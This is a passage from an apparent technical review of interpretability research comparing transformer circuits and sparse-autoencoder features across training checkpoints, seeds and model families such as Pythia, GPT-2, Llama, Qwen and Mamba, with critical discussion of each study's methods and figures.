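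Models of different sizes learned each task after a similar amount of training. Beyond a certain size, larger models learned no faster, and sometimes learned more slowly. On indirect object identification, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as fast as Pythia 160M.

The components behind these abilities also formed at similar points in training. In most models, induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens, as did successor heads, which turn "Thursday" into "Friday" and help with the greater-than task. Name movers formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as the models learned indirect object identification or just before.

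#### Heads that change roles

Individual heads kept gaining and losing roles after a circuit had formed. In Pythia 160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Head 9 of layer 5, the main successor head, lost that behaviour near the end of training, just as head 0 of layer 11 gained more of it. The model's performance stayed steady throughout, but a circuit diagram that names particular heads can be out of date a few checkpoints later.

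To find out whether the algorithm changed too, the researchers worked out how the fully trained Pythia 160M identifies indirect objects, then measured three steps of that algorithm at earlier checkpoints. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the heads responsible for it by the effect of ablating everything that could have performed the same step. The ratios remained stable while the heads changed roles. Most were above 50%, and the ratio for the heads that directly determine the answer was above 70%.

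These ratios show that the known steps continued to matter, but a ratio of 70% means those steps don't account for almost a third of the effect. The ratios also would not reveal a second route to the answer that developed alongside the first. There is therefore good evidence that the main steps of one circuit remained stable, but much weaker evidence that everything the model does on the task did.

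The same three steps were important in the larger models, though only the circuit in Pythia 160M lacked duplicate-token heads. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow a greater variety of algorithms. They studied only one training run per size, so their results on size don't show whether circuits differ between seeds.

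#### Why the timing agrees

The order of the training data is unlikely to explain why Pythia models develop on a common schedule. The original models all read the same text in the same order, but van der Wal and colleagues reshuffled the data for each new seed, and Trott found that previous-token heads still formed at around step 1,000. The mixture of text may still matter. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models first learn the skills that are useful most often, and shuffling the same documents wouldn't change which skills those are.

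The training settings may also explain the timing. Pythia's learning rate peaks at around step 2,000, near the point where the models change fastest. All sizes use the same batch size, so step 1,000 always means 2 billion tokens, and these experiments can't show whether the number of updates, the amount of text or the learning rate determines when the changes happen. Induction heads appeared after a similar number of tokens in the Anthropic models of Olsson and colleagues, so the timing is not peculiar to Pythia. Training one model with several batch sizes and warm-up periods would be a more direct test.

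### When seeds may reach different solutions

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott report the clearest sign that models of the same design can reach different solutions when trained from different seeds. They studied how Pythia models use a modifier to work out the meaning of an ambiguous noun, as in "marinated lamb". They measured success by how well a model's representations predicted people's judgements of how related two uses of a word are. This ability developed in much the same way during training in every seed of Pythia 14M, but the heads that attended most to the modifier were in different layers in different seeds.

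Rivière and Trott conclude that models with the same design can have the same ability but use different mechanisms. But a difference in layer is only weak evidence of a different algorithm, because a head in layer 3 of one run may do exactly what a head in layer 4 of another run does. The heads in Pythia 14M were also not robust to changes in the modifier's position, and they may partly be previous-token heads. In that case, the variation in layers could be the same variation that Trott found. Showing that two seeds use different algorithms would require tracing the circuit in each.

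The paper also says that the models with different seeds were trained on the same tokens in the same order, but van der Wal and colleagues changed the starting weights and the composition of the batches together. Either change could have caused the difference in layers.

The comparison of sizes gives better evidence of different mechanisms. Some heads in Pythia 410M still attended to the modifier when it moved or became a different part of speech, but no head in Pythia 14M did. Ablating heads also reduced performance about 30 times as much in the small model as in the large one. This is partly because the small model has only 24 heads, while the large one has 384, several of which probably do overlapping work. But someone who studied only Pythia 14M would have described heads with a narrower function than those in the larger model.

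Other experiments found close agreement between seeds. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs from four seeds. They estimated how changes in each of its 16 heads would affect the prediction of different tokens, and drew a map that places tokens close together if the changes affect them similarly. The maps had the same overall layout in all four runs, with repeated sequences separating from other text as the induction circuit formed. The comparison was mostly visual, and such a small model has few ways to differ between seeds, since its induction heads can form only in the second layer.

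Checks with only a few seeds can miss an alternative solution. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small transformers trained on nested brackets. It added three seeds of its basic model and two of a harder version, and reports that its findings don't depend on a single seed. If one training run in five reached a different solution, three extra runs would miss it about half the time. Nine extra runs, the number in PolyPythias, would miss it 13% of the time.

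## Circuits compared across model families

A change of seed is enough to move an attention head to another layer. Models from different families also differ in design, training text and tokeniser, so their circuits can look quite different even when they do a task the same way. A comparison between families can have three results:

- *The same algorithm in different places.* Both models take the same steps, but the components that carry them out have different positions.
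- *The same components with different importance.* Both models have the same kinds of component, but removing one kind does much more harm in one model than in the other.
- *A different algorithm.* The models take different steps to reach the answer.

Ranking components by importance isn't enough to show whether two models use the same algorithm. For example, a model that used GPT-2 small's algorithm to identify indirect objects but had no backup name movers would seem to depend on its name movers far more than GPT-2 small does.

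### Factual recall

#### Causal tracing

A model that completes "Wallmerod, a town in" with "Germany" must have learned the fact in training, since the prompt doesn't contain it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced *causal tracing* to find the components that supply such facts. It takes three runs:

1. Run the prompt normally and save every component's output.
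2. Run it again with random noise added to the token vectors of the subject, "Wallmerod", so that the model can't tell which town it is. The probability of "Germany" falls.
3. Run the noised prompt once more, but give one component its saved output from the normal run at one token position.

The component's *indirect effect* is the amount of probability that this last step brings back:

IE = P_restored(answer) − P_noised(answer)

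Suppose noise cuts the probability of "Germany" from 60% to 5%, and restoring one MLP raises it to 25%. That MLP's indirect effect is then 20 percentage points. Averaging this effect over many prompts gives the average indirect effect.

In GPT models, MLPs in the early to middle layers had the largest effects on factual recall at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs store facts, and they developed a way to edit a fact by changing one MLP's weights. If another model family stores facts elsewhere, the same edit might not work in that family.

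*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on 17 models: four sizes of GPT-2, GPT-J, three Llama models, five Qwen2.5 models and four DeepSeek models. The DeepSeek models are fine-tuned versions of three Qwen models and one Llama model, so they aren't a separate family. For each model, the researchers took 100 prompts that it completed correctly and intervened at the last subject token in three ways.

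#### Restoration, severing and knockout

In restoration, the last step of causal tracing, GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B showed the familiar pattern of large effects in early MLPs. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model built on a 1.5B Qwen model, early attention layers had large effects.

*Severing* starts from a restored state but holds one module at its noised output. If the benefit of restoration disappears, the restored information was reaching the answer through that module. Choe and colleagues severed the layers where each module's effect was most concentrated. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient:

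G = Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j| / (2L Σ_i x_i)

Here x_i is the average indirect effect in layer i, and L is the number of layers. G is 0 if every layer has the same effect, and (L − 1)/L if one layer has all of it. In the two Qwen-based models, the effect of attention was highly concentrated in the fourth layer, but severing attention there had very little effect, as the table shows.

| Model | Loss of effect, attention severed | Loss of effect, MLP severed |
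| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 31.32% | 69.52% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.82% | 89.40% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.25% | 83.55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.14% | 83.60% |

On this test, Qwen2.5-1.5B looks almost the same as Llama-3.2-1B, and GPT-2 XL stands out. Choe and colleagues attribute Qwen's low attention figure to the method, arguing that information blocked in one attention layer can take another path, while information blocked in an MLP cannot. This may be true, but it would also apply to Llama, whose attention figure is nearly as low, and they accept that attention matters little in that model.

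They then used a *knockout* method from Geva and colleagues (2023), which sets a module's output at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers. They measured what share of the model's 50 most likely output tokens resembled words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Knocking out early MLPs substantially lowered this share in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, as did knocking out early attention in the two Qwen-based models.

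The knockout results are hard to compare between models, partly because five layers are 31% of Llama-3.2-1B, 18% of Qwen2.5-1.5B and 10% of GPT-2 XL. The score also measures whether the output is on topic, and a model can name many things connected with Wallmerod without naming Germany. A word counts as a match if a separate language model gives it a similarity of at least 0.7 to a Wikipedia word, so "combat" matches "fight" (0.71) but "movie" doesn't match "cinema" (0.68).

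#### What early attention might contribute

Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen stores much of its factual knowledge in early attention layers. Restoring a component's output can't show this, because it brings back everything the component normally passes on. After noise is added, the last subject token no longer identifies the subject, so restoring an attention layer that only supplies the subject's name would have a large effect even if the fact were stored in a later MLP.

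That account fits all three experiments on Qwen. Restoring early attention helps because it brings back the name. Severing the MLPs removes most of the benefit because they look up the fact, and knocking out attention hurts because the MLPs lose part of their input. If the account is right, Qwen recalls facts by the same algorithm as GPT-2 but relies more on attention to identify the subject. The paper's results fit this explanation at least as well as they fit the "fundamentally different mechanisms" described in its abstract. According to its appendix, both attention and MLPs contribute in the Qwen family.

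The researchers also tested whether Qwen needs attention only to join the pieces of long names. They wrote 100 prompts with single-token subjects, and early attention still stood out in Qwen. This counts against the idea, but attention could still be passing on the identity of a single token, because a head can attend to its own position. In all the models tested on these prompts, the token just after the subject became more important.

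#### Exceptions within families

The contrast between Llama and Qwen is less clear across all 17 models. Early attention contributed significantly under restoration in GPT-2 Large, unlike in the other GPT models. Blocking early MLPs caused the largest loss in Llama-3.1-8B, but blocking early attention caused a clear loss in Llama-3.2-3B, even though restoration had shown no clear role for attention in that model. Llama-3.2-3B is a cut-down version of Llama-3.1-8B, so closely related, similarly designed models gave different results.

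The DeepSeek models mostly resembled the models they came from. Recall depended on early MLPs in the one built on Llama 8B, and on both early attention and early MLPs in the one built on Qwen 14B. This suggests that fine-tuning on R1's answers did not change the pattern. The results for the one built on Qwen 7B were inconsistent, and Choe and colleagues do not explain them.

#### Architecture, training data or tokeniser

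Choe and colleagues compared the models' designs to find what might cause the difference. The last row gives their judgement of where recall is concentrated.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | 16 | 32 | 28 | 48 |
| MLP width | 8,192 | 14,336 | 8,960 | 13,824 |
| Attention heads in total | 512 | 1,024 | 336 | 1,920 |
| Shared keys and values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
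| Vocabulary | 128,256 | 128,256 | 151,936 | 152,064 |
| Main site of recall | Early MLPs | Early MLPs | Early attention | Early attention |

The number of heads can't explain the pattern, since the Qwen models have both the fewest and the most. MLP width doesn't separate the families either, and sharing keys and values between heads can't explain the difference because all four models do it. Vocabulary size does separate the families, and GPT-2 XL also fits the trend, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and recall in early MLPs. But any other trait that all the Qwen models share and the others lack would fit equally well.

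Choe and colleagues don't examine two other differences that could help explain why recall works differently in Qwen2.5 and Llama. Qwen2.5, unlike Llama, adds learned biases to its queries, keys and values. Llama's tokeniser also normally puts a start marker before the prompt, but Qwen's doesn't, so in Qwen a subject at the start of the prompt occupies the first position, which many heads use as an attention sink. Neither difference can be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 also has the biases and normally has no start marker, yet its recall depends mainly on MLPs.

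The remaining factor is the training data, which neither Meta nor Alibaba has released. Researchers can't separate its effects from those of the model design by comparing finished models. They would need to train both designs on the same text with the same tokeniser, as Bertsch and colleagues did to study long inputs.

### Facts against false statements in the prompt

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B on prompts where recalling a fact and copying from the prompt give different answers. One such prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model that recalls the fact answers "Apple", and one that copies the prompt answers "Google". The paper reported that a few attention heads determine which answer the model gives in both models.

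Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated Ortu and colleagues' experiments and extended them to Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the correct answer was the top prediction for 9,137 of Pythia's 10,000 prompts and only 5,179 of GPT-2 small's, although Ortu and colleagues had said this was true of every prompt in each model's set. Dotsinski and colleagues made new sets, keeping only prompts where the model predicted the correct answer without the false statement and predicted either the correct or the false answer with it.

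#### Results in the original models

The main findings held in both original models. Attention layers influenced the choice between the two answers more than MLPs did. In GPT-2 small, the largest contribution towards the false answer was about 1.3 logits from an attention layer, compared with about 0.7 from an MLP. The most influential heads attended to the false answer in the prompt. Those that favoured the true answer lowered the score of the false one ("Google") but did little to raise the score of the true one ("Apple").

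To test these heads, the researchers multiplied the attention that the last token pays to the false answer:

A_ij ← α · A_ij, with α = 5

In GPT-2 small, boosting head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 raised the share of true answers from 5.0% to 46.1% among prompts where the model gave either the true or the false answer. The paper calls this ablation, although it makes the heads stronger. These two heads are also the negative name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit, so the same components do similar work in two tasks.

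#### Results in Llama

Dotsinski and colleagues found much less specialisation in Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off the one head that clearly favoured the false answer raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%, and boosting the two heads that most favoured the true answer raised it by the same amount.

This doesn't establish that Llama uses a different algorithm. Dotsinski and colleagues chose the heads with the logit lens, which measures only a head's direct effect on the output. A head that affects the output through later layers could be decisive and still score low. One sign that the lens missed something is that about half of each answer's final score appeared in the last layer. They acknowledge that either the lens failed to find specialised heads or Llama spreads the work over more heads. Path patching could help decide between these explanations.

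#### The effects of wording

Changing the prompt affected the results as much as changing the model. When GPT-2 small was asked "What company developed iPhone?" after the false statement, it gave the true answer on 49.8% of prompts without any boosting. The original prompt repeated the same sentence, which evidently encouraged copying. Rewording the prompt changed the scores less in Pythia and Llama.

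Boosting the two heads raised the share of true answers to the questions from 50% to 64% across all 4,329 prompts. It appeared to work even better on the questions because the 94.0% share of true answers leaves out about 1,400 prompts where the boosted model gave neither answer. Much of the apparent gain came from suppressing "Google", which often left the model with some other wrong answer.

Even the prompt's first word affected the results. GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 1.9% of prompts when "Review" replaced "Redefine", and on 6.4% when "Assess" did. With the two heads boosted, the share ranged from 30.8% for "Review" to 50.2% for "Validate". An experiment with only one opening word could therefore show a strong or a fairly modest effect from the same heads, depending on the word.

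#### The effects of subject matter

More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts concerned vehicles or computers. Most of these were about which company makes a product, and the product's name often begins with the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". Such prompts make the model appear to recall the fact at the subject's position, when the answer is already written there. In prompts about arts and entertainment, where the answer is usually a nationality or a language, the subject's position contributed little.

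Boosting the two heads made true answers more common than false ones in only three categories: vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms. In the others, GPT-2 small still mostly copied the false statement. Dotsinski and colleagues saw a weaker effect on another dataset, MQuAKE, but only 228 of its prompts passed their filters. The choice of heads therefore seems to depend on the subject matter, even within a single model. If a comparison between families used different facts for each model, the effect of subject matter could look like a difference between families.

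### One discovery method in six families

Seth and colleagues used the same gradient method, from their CircuitKIT toolkit, to find circuits for indirect object identification and the greater-than task in six model families. The table gives the share of each model's performance that its circuit recovered when the researchers replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from an altered prompt ("patched") or with zeros ("zeroed").

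| Model | Indirect object, patched | Indirect object, zeroed | Greater-than, patched | Greater-than, zeroed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0.973 | 0.700 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.914 | 0.542 | 0.978 | 0.805 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.000 | 0.346 | 1.000 | 0.654 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.244 | 0.951 | 0.858 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.000 | 0.799 | 0.995 | 0.961 |
| Phi-2 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.907 |

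The patching scores are all high, but this is less impressive given that each circuit contains about 70% of the model's heads and MLPs (371 of 528 in Llama-3.2-1B). Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small includes only 18% of the heads. Seth and colleagues also tested random selections of the same size as their circuits. The circuits always scored higher, but for indirect object identification in Gemma, the circuit's score was only 1.2 times that of the random selection.

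Seth and colleagues also repeated the search on three samples of prompts for each model and task. The overlap between circuits, measured as the number of components in both divided by the number in either, averaged between 0.80 and 0.92. Two random selections of 70% of the components would overlap by about 0.54, since they would share 49% of all components and cover 91% between them. The method finds something stable in each model, but a good part of the overlap comes from the size of the circuits.

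The experiment shows that a gradient method designed to find circuits runs on all six families and gives repeatable results. Seth and colleagues never compared one family's circuit with another's, so the high scores don't show whether all six families use the same algorithm or each uses its own.

### Four tasks in three models

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared the circuits themselves. The study covers Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE. The four tasks were:

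- indirect object identification
- greater-than
- continuing a sequence, such as the days of the week
- variable binding, in which the model reads where two people live and must name the city of one of them

All names, numbers and other words in the prompts were single tokens in all three models, so differences between tokenisers can't explain the results.

Xu first selected heads whose attention fitted a role, such as attending to the previous token or to the subject's name. He then replaced their outputs with averages and measured the change in accuracy. The table shows the group whose replacement lowered accuracy the most, with the change in percentage points.

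| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object | Previous-token heads, −82 | S-inhibition heads, −32 | Name movers, −18 |
| Greater-than | Heads attending to the start year, −69 | No group had much effect | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Sequences | Heads selected for attending to their own position, −38 | Heads attending to their own position, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
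| Variable binding | Heads attending to the right city, after filtering, −16 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

#### Checking the controls

Removing any five heads may harm a model, so Xu also removed random heads from the same layers, with ten random draws for each comparison. These controls changed some conclusions. In a single random draw, removing other heads from OLMo had improved indirect object identification by 5 points. Over ten draws, removing them reduced performance by an average of 6.6 points, which makes the 32-point loss from removing the S-inhibition heads less exceptional but still large.

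For sequences in OLMo, the control weakens the result considerably. All five selected heads are in the first layer, and removing five random heads from that layer caused an average loss of 57.5 points. Most of the 81-point loss from removing the selected heads could therefore come from damage to the processing of the input, regardless of what those heads normally do.

Xu reports no ten-draw control for the previous-token heads, which account for several of the largest effects. Removing these heads from Pythia lowered accuracy on indirect object identification by 82 points but left accuracy on the greater-than task unchanged, which is some indirect evidence that removing them doesn't simply break the model. The groups of heads also differ in size, because Xu took the top five for most roles but every head above a threshold for the previous-token role. The effects in the table therefore aren't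 directly comparable across roles.

Xu reports that GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57% of prompts and concludes that the model can't do the task, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%. The two studies used different templates, and Xu chose names that were single tokens in the other three models but not necessarily in GPT-2. Neither difference seems likely to explain such a large gap, so someone should rerun Xu's test before relying on it.

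#### Different circuits or different backups

Xu says that no two of the 12 combinations have the same most important group with an effect of the same size. That condition is easily met, because two measured effects are rarely equal. Even so, variable binding is nearly an exception. Removing the previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 32.0 points from 79.0% in OLMo and by 37.6 points from 91.0% in OLMoE, a loss of about 41% of the starting accuracy in each model.

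The indirect object results differ more clearly between models, but the models may still use the same algorithm. In GPT-2 small, previous-token heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers all belong to one circuit. Each of the three newer models may contain that whole circuit but have backups for different parts of it. In Pythia, removing the name movers alone raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing the S-inhibition heads alone lowered it by 33. Removing both lowered it by 53 points and reduced the average logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47. The name movers therefore mattered once the S-inhibition heads were removed, as one would expect if each group can compensate for the loss of the other.

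Sun and Toneva's test suggests that GPT-2 and Pythia use partly different algorithms for this task. Xu's experiments can't confirm this because they test which heads matter, not what the heads pass to each other.

#### The choice of measure

In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads hardly changed accuracy but reduced the average logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. OLMo showed the same pattern on the greater-than task, where removing the selected heads lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points but reduced the difference in scores by 1.98. A study that measured only accuracy would have missed both effects and might have reported that these heads do nothing.

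Accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to the task. Removing the previous-token heads raised OLMoE's accuracy on indirect object identification by 26 points. Before the removal, OLMoE gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but its accuracy was only 58.6% because it often predicted a word that wasn't a name. The improvement must have come almost entirely from making such words less likely, so it doesn't show that previous-token heads interfere with choosing between the names.

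Pythia's result on variable binding also needs careful interpretation. Xu first selected five heads that attend to the right city, and removing them raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of these heads attend mainly to the first token and only secondarily to the city. When Xu excluded such heads from the selection, the resulting group did support the task. In OLMo, the same filter excluded heads that the task needed, because 78% of OLMo's heads attend mainly to the first token. Xu therefore recommends removing selected heads one at a time to see which help and which interfere.

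#### A possible effect of experts

Previous-token heads were the most important group for OLMoE on three of the four tasks. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models in general build more complicated circuits on top of these heads, perhaps because sparse experts need a reliable way to move information between positions. The evidence is thin, because OLMoE is the only such model in the study, and on the greater-than task its previous-token heads beat the task-specific ones by just 1.4 points. Xu proposes testing other mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral and DBRX.

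### Predicting one model's circuit from another's

If two models use the same algorithm in different places, a circuit in one should help researchers find the circuit in the other. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried this with pairs of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. They first scored every head and MLP in a smaller model by its importance for a task. A learned matrix W then turns these scores, s, into a value between 0 and 1 for each component of the larger model:

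m = σ(sW)

For Llama 1B and 3B, with 528 and 700 components, W contains 369,600 numbers. To train it, the researchers ran the larger model on an altered prompt and mixed in its activations from the original prompt:

activation_j = m_j × original_j + (1 − m_j) × altered_j

If m_j is 1, component j gets its original activation back, and if m_j is 0, it keeps the altered one. Training adjusts W to minimise

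KL(P_original ‖ P_mixed) + λ × average of m

The first term is small when the mixture reproduces the model's normal predictions. The second penalises large circuits, since restoring every component would trivially reproduce them. The researchers trained W on five tasks and tested it on a sixth. They also tried training it on the test task itself or on a related one.

#### How much transfers

Shao and colleagues scored each predicted circuit by the area under MIB's faithfulness curve and compared it with a circuit found directly in the larger model. Predictions from Llama 1B to 3B averaged 0.44 on tasks left out of training, while direct search averaged 0.38 and an untrained W averaged 0.25.

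The method beat direct search, but direct search was a weak baseline here. It scored 0.28 on indirect object identification, 0.26 on addition and 0.25 on subtraction, hardly better than an untrained matrix. On these tasks, the predicted circuits showed that the method had found useful components, but there was no good circuit to compare them with.

Results for the other pairs were much weaker. The table gives the best result for each pair on a multiple-choice task. Shao and colleagues report the predicted score as a percentage of the direct score. That percentage includes what an untrained matrix achieves, so the last column subtracts the untrained score from both scores before taking the percentage.

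| Models | Untrained | Predicted | Direct | Reported recovery | Recovery above untrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

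Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit sometimes outperforms the whole model. The untrained baseline accounts for almost all of the 28% recovery in Qwen. The difference in size doesn't explain the weak results, since Qwen 1.5B and 3B are closer in size than Llama 1B and 3B.

#### What the smaller model contributes

W learns from the larger model's predictions, so it could find useful components without much help from the smaller model. To check, Shao and colleagues shuffled the smaller model's scores after training. On subtraction, the result fell from 0.49 to 0.25, so the scores clearly mattered there, but on indirect object identification it fell only from 0.31 to 0.28. Shuffling also gives W inputs unlike those in its training, which alone could lower the results. A stricter control would train a single set of values for the larger model on the same five tasks, without using a smaller model.

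The researchers also tried matching components by relative depth, without any training. This scored 0.25 on every task, no better than an untrained W. The rule spreads a layer's importance across whole layers of the larger model and can't pick out individual heads, so the low score is weak evidence about whether the right components are at similar depths. It does show that knowing a circuit's approximate depth isn't enough to recover it.

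In all six pairs, both models come from the same family. Transfer worked best between Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, possibly because of their shared ancestry. The method doesn't require the two models to have the same design, because W can connect any two lists of components. Researchers could therefore run the same experiment from Llama to Qwen.

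## Features compared across model families

Researchers can compare features across models without choosing a task, whereas to compare circuits they have to pick a task and find the circuit for it in each model. They can also count how many of one model's features have a counterpart in another.

### Matching features from two models

The basic method is an extension of the one for matching neurons across seeds:

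1. Train an SAE on each model's activations.
2. Run both models on the same text and record how active each feature is on each token.
3. For every feature in one model, calculate its correlation with every feature in the other, and keep the highest.
4. Compare these best correlations with a baseline.

As with neurons, the baseline shows how high the best correlation would be by chance. Comparing two SAEs trained on the same model is just as useful, because it gives an upper reference point. If those SAEs match imperfectly, SAEs from two different models shouldn't be expected to match more closely.

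Tokens don't line up between models with different tokenisers. One model may have "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Researchers can group each model's tokens into the shortest stretches that cover the same text in every model, then compare activations at the last token of each stretch.

### A transformer and Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used this method to compare Pythia 160M with a 130-million-weight Mamba, a language model that, unlike Pythia, has no attention heads. The comparison isolates the effect of architecture fairly well, since both models use the same tokeniser, were trained on the Pile and have a residual stream 768 numbers wide.

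The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. They recorded activations on a million tokens and found the best match in Mamba for every Pythia feature. The correlation between matched features averaged 0.74, and more than 30% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95. By contrast, the two models' neurons showed almost no similarity.

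Two controls make the 0.74 average match between Pythia and Mamba easier to interpret. When the researchers matched Pythia with another Pythia trained from a different seed, the average was 0.76. When they trained a second set of SAEs on the *same* Pythia, it was 0.81. The Pythia-Mamba average is therefore 0.26 short of a perfect match, but 0.19 of that gap appears even when the model is the same. Changing the seed accounts for another 0.05, and changing the architecture for only 0.02.

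The last figure is probably a little too low, because a high best correlation is more likely when there are more candidates. Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia feature had about 590,000 candidates there, compared with 295,000 in the other Pythia. Results also varied by feature. For more than 60% of features, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the one in the other Pythia, but for 90% the difference ranged from −0.22 to 0.14, so some features had much worse matches in Mamba and others had better ones.

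The best matches are the least interesting. Wang and colleagues found that feature pairs with a correlation near 1 mostly respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a digit. A feature for an opening bracket will match the bracket feature of almost any model with the same tokeniser, even if the two models use brackets differently. More complex features mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and those below 0.2 were usually impossible to interpret. The average correlation of 0.74 therefore depends partly on how many simple features the SAEs contain.

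Matching features tended to be at the same relative depth, so a feature in Pythia's layer 4 usually matched one around Mamba's layer 8. The researchers repeated the experiment with RWKV, another architecture without standard attention, and got similar results with slightly lower correlations.

#### Induction without attention heads

Mamba can also complete repeated sequences, although it has no heads to look back at earlier tokens. Each layer instead keeps a running state h, which it updates at every position:

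c_i = SiLU(conv(x_i, x_(i−1), x_(i−2), x_(i−3)))

h_i = F_a(c_i) ⊙ h_(i−1) + F_b(c_i)

Here x_i is the layer's input at position i. The convolution (conv) mixes it with the inputs at the previous three positions, and SiLU is an activation function. F_a determines how much of the old state the layer keeps, and F_b determines what it adds. Any information the layer's state carries from further back than those three positions has to be in h.

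Wang and colleagues used path patching on random sequences in which a token A is followed by B and later appears again. Replacing the state just before the second A lowered the score of B by 8 to 10 logits in one layer and changed it by at most 2 in any other. Changing what entered that layer's state at B had practically no effect, but changing what entered it one position later lowered the score by 9 to 17 logits. At that later position, the convolution was combining information from A and B.

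When a text begins "Mary Smith called" and "Mary" appears again later, a transformer's induction circuit relies on a record of "Mary" stored at "Smith". Mamba stores the pair "Mary Smith" in its state one token later, at "called". The researchers call this the *off-by-one* pattern, and their preliminary look at indirect object identification showed it too. They don't know why it occurs, since the convolution at "Smith" already covers both words and Mamba could store the pair there.

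Both models associate B with the token before it and retrieve B when that token returns, so at that level they can fairly be said to use "the same algorithm". A transformer normally needs two attention layers to do this, while a single Mamba layer can do it by joining neighbouring tokens with its convolution and storing the result in its state. This fits Olsson and colleagues' results with modified one-layer transformers. But the evidence that the circuits correspond is qualitative, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because they had no measure of circuit similarity.

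### SAEs trained twice on the same model

The control with two sets of SAEs suggests that the SAEs themselves can complicate any comparison of this kind. An SAE is a trained network with random starting weights, so another training run can divide the same activations into different features.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how the amount of training data affects the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn. They trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25, 50 or 500 million tokens and paired the features of each smaller run one to one with those of the largest. Because paired features can still point in quite different directions, they also counted strict matches, which require high similarity. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features matched strictly with 5 million tokens and 29% with 50 million.

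Yet the SAEs trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as those trained on 500 million. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features another SAE would find. The experiment compares different amounts of data, so it doesn't show how well two identical runs would agree. The paper also states that each activation was used only once and that the number of training steps was the same for every amount of data. Both can be true only if the smaller runs used much smaller batches, and batch size might itself have affected the features.

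Ghosh and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that SAEs trained on identical data with different seeds learn substantially different features. They also cite later work suggesting that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in the same small subspaces from run to run. If so, two SAEs can represent the same subspace of a model's activations with different features, and the information in the models would be more alike than a count of matching features suggests.

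Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, measured agreement between SAEs from four model families and between two SAEs trained on the same Qwen3 model. The table shows their results alongside those for Pythia and Mamba.

| What differs | Wang and colleagues, average correlation | Ognev and colleagues, median correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the SAE's seed | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| The language model's seed | 0.76 | Not measured |
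| The language model's architecture or family | 0.74 | 0.45 |

Agreement within one model is about the same in both studies, but agreement between models is far lower in the second. One likely reason is that Pythia and Mamba share a tokeniser and training text, while Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 share neither. If so, the training data and tokeniser affect a model's features more than whether it uses attention. However, the studies also searched different layers. Wang and colleagues looked for a match in every layer, while Ognev and colleagues used a single layer about 85% of the way through each model. The figure of 0.77 also comes from just one pair of SAEs.

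### One dictionary for several models

An alternative is to train a single dictionary for all the models, so that a given feature number refers to the same thing in each. Researchers don't have to match features afterwards, and when they work out what a feature means in one model, they can try the same label in the others.

#### SharedSAE

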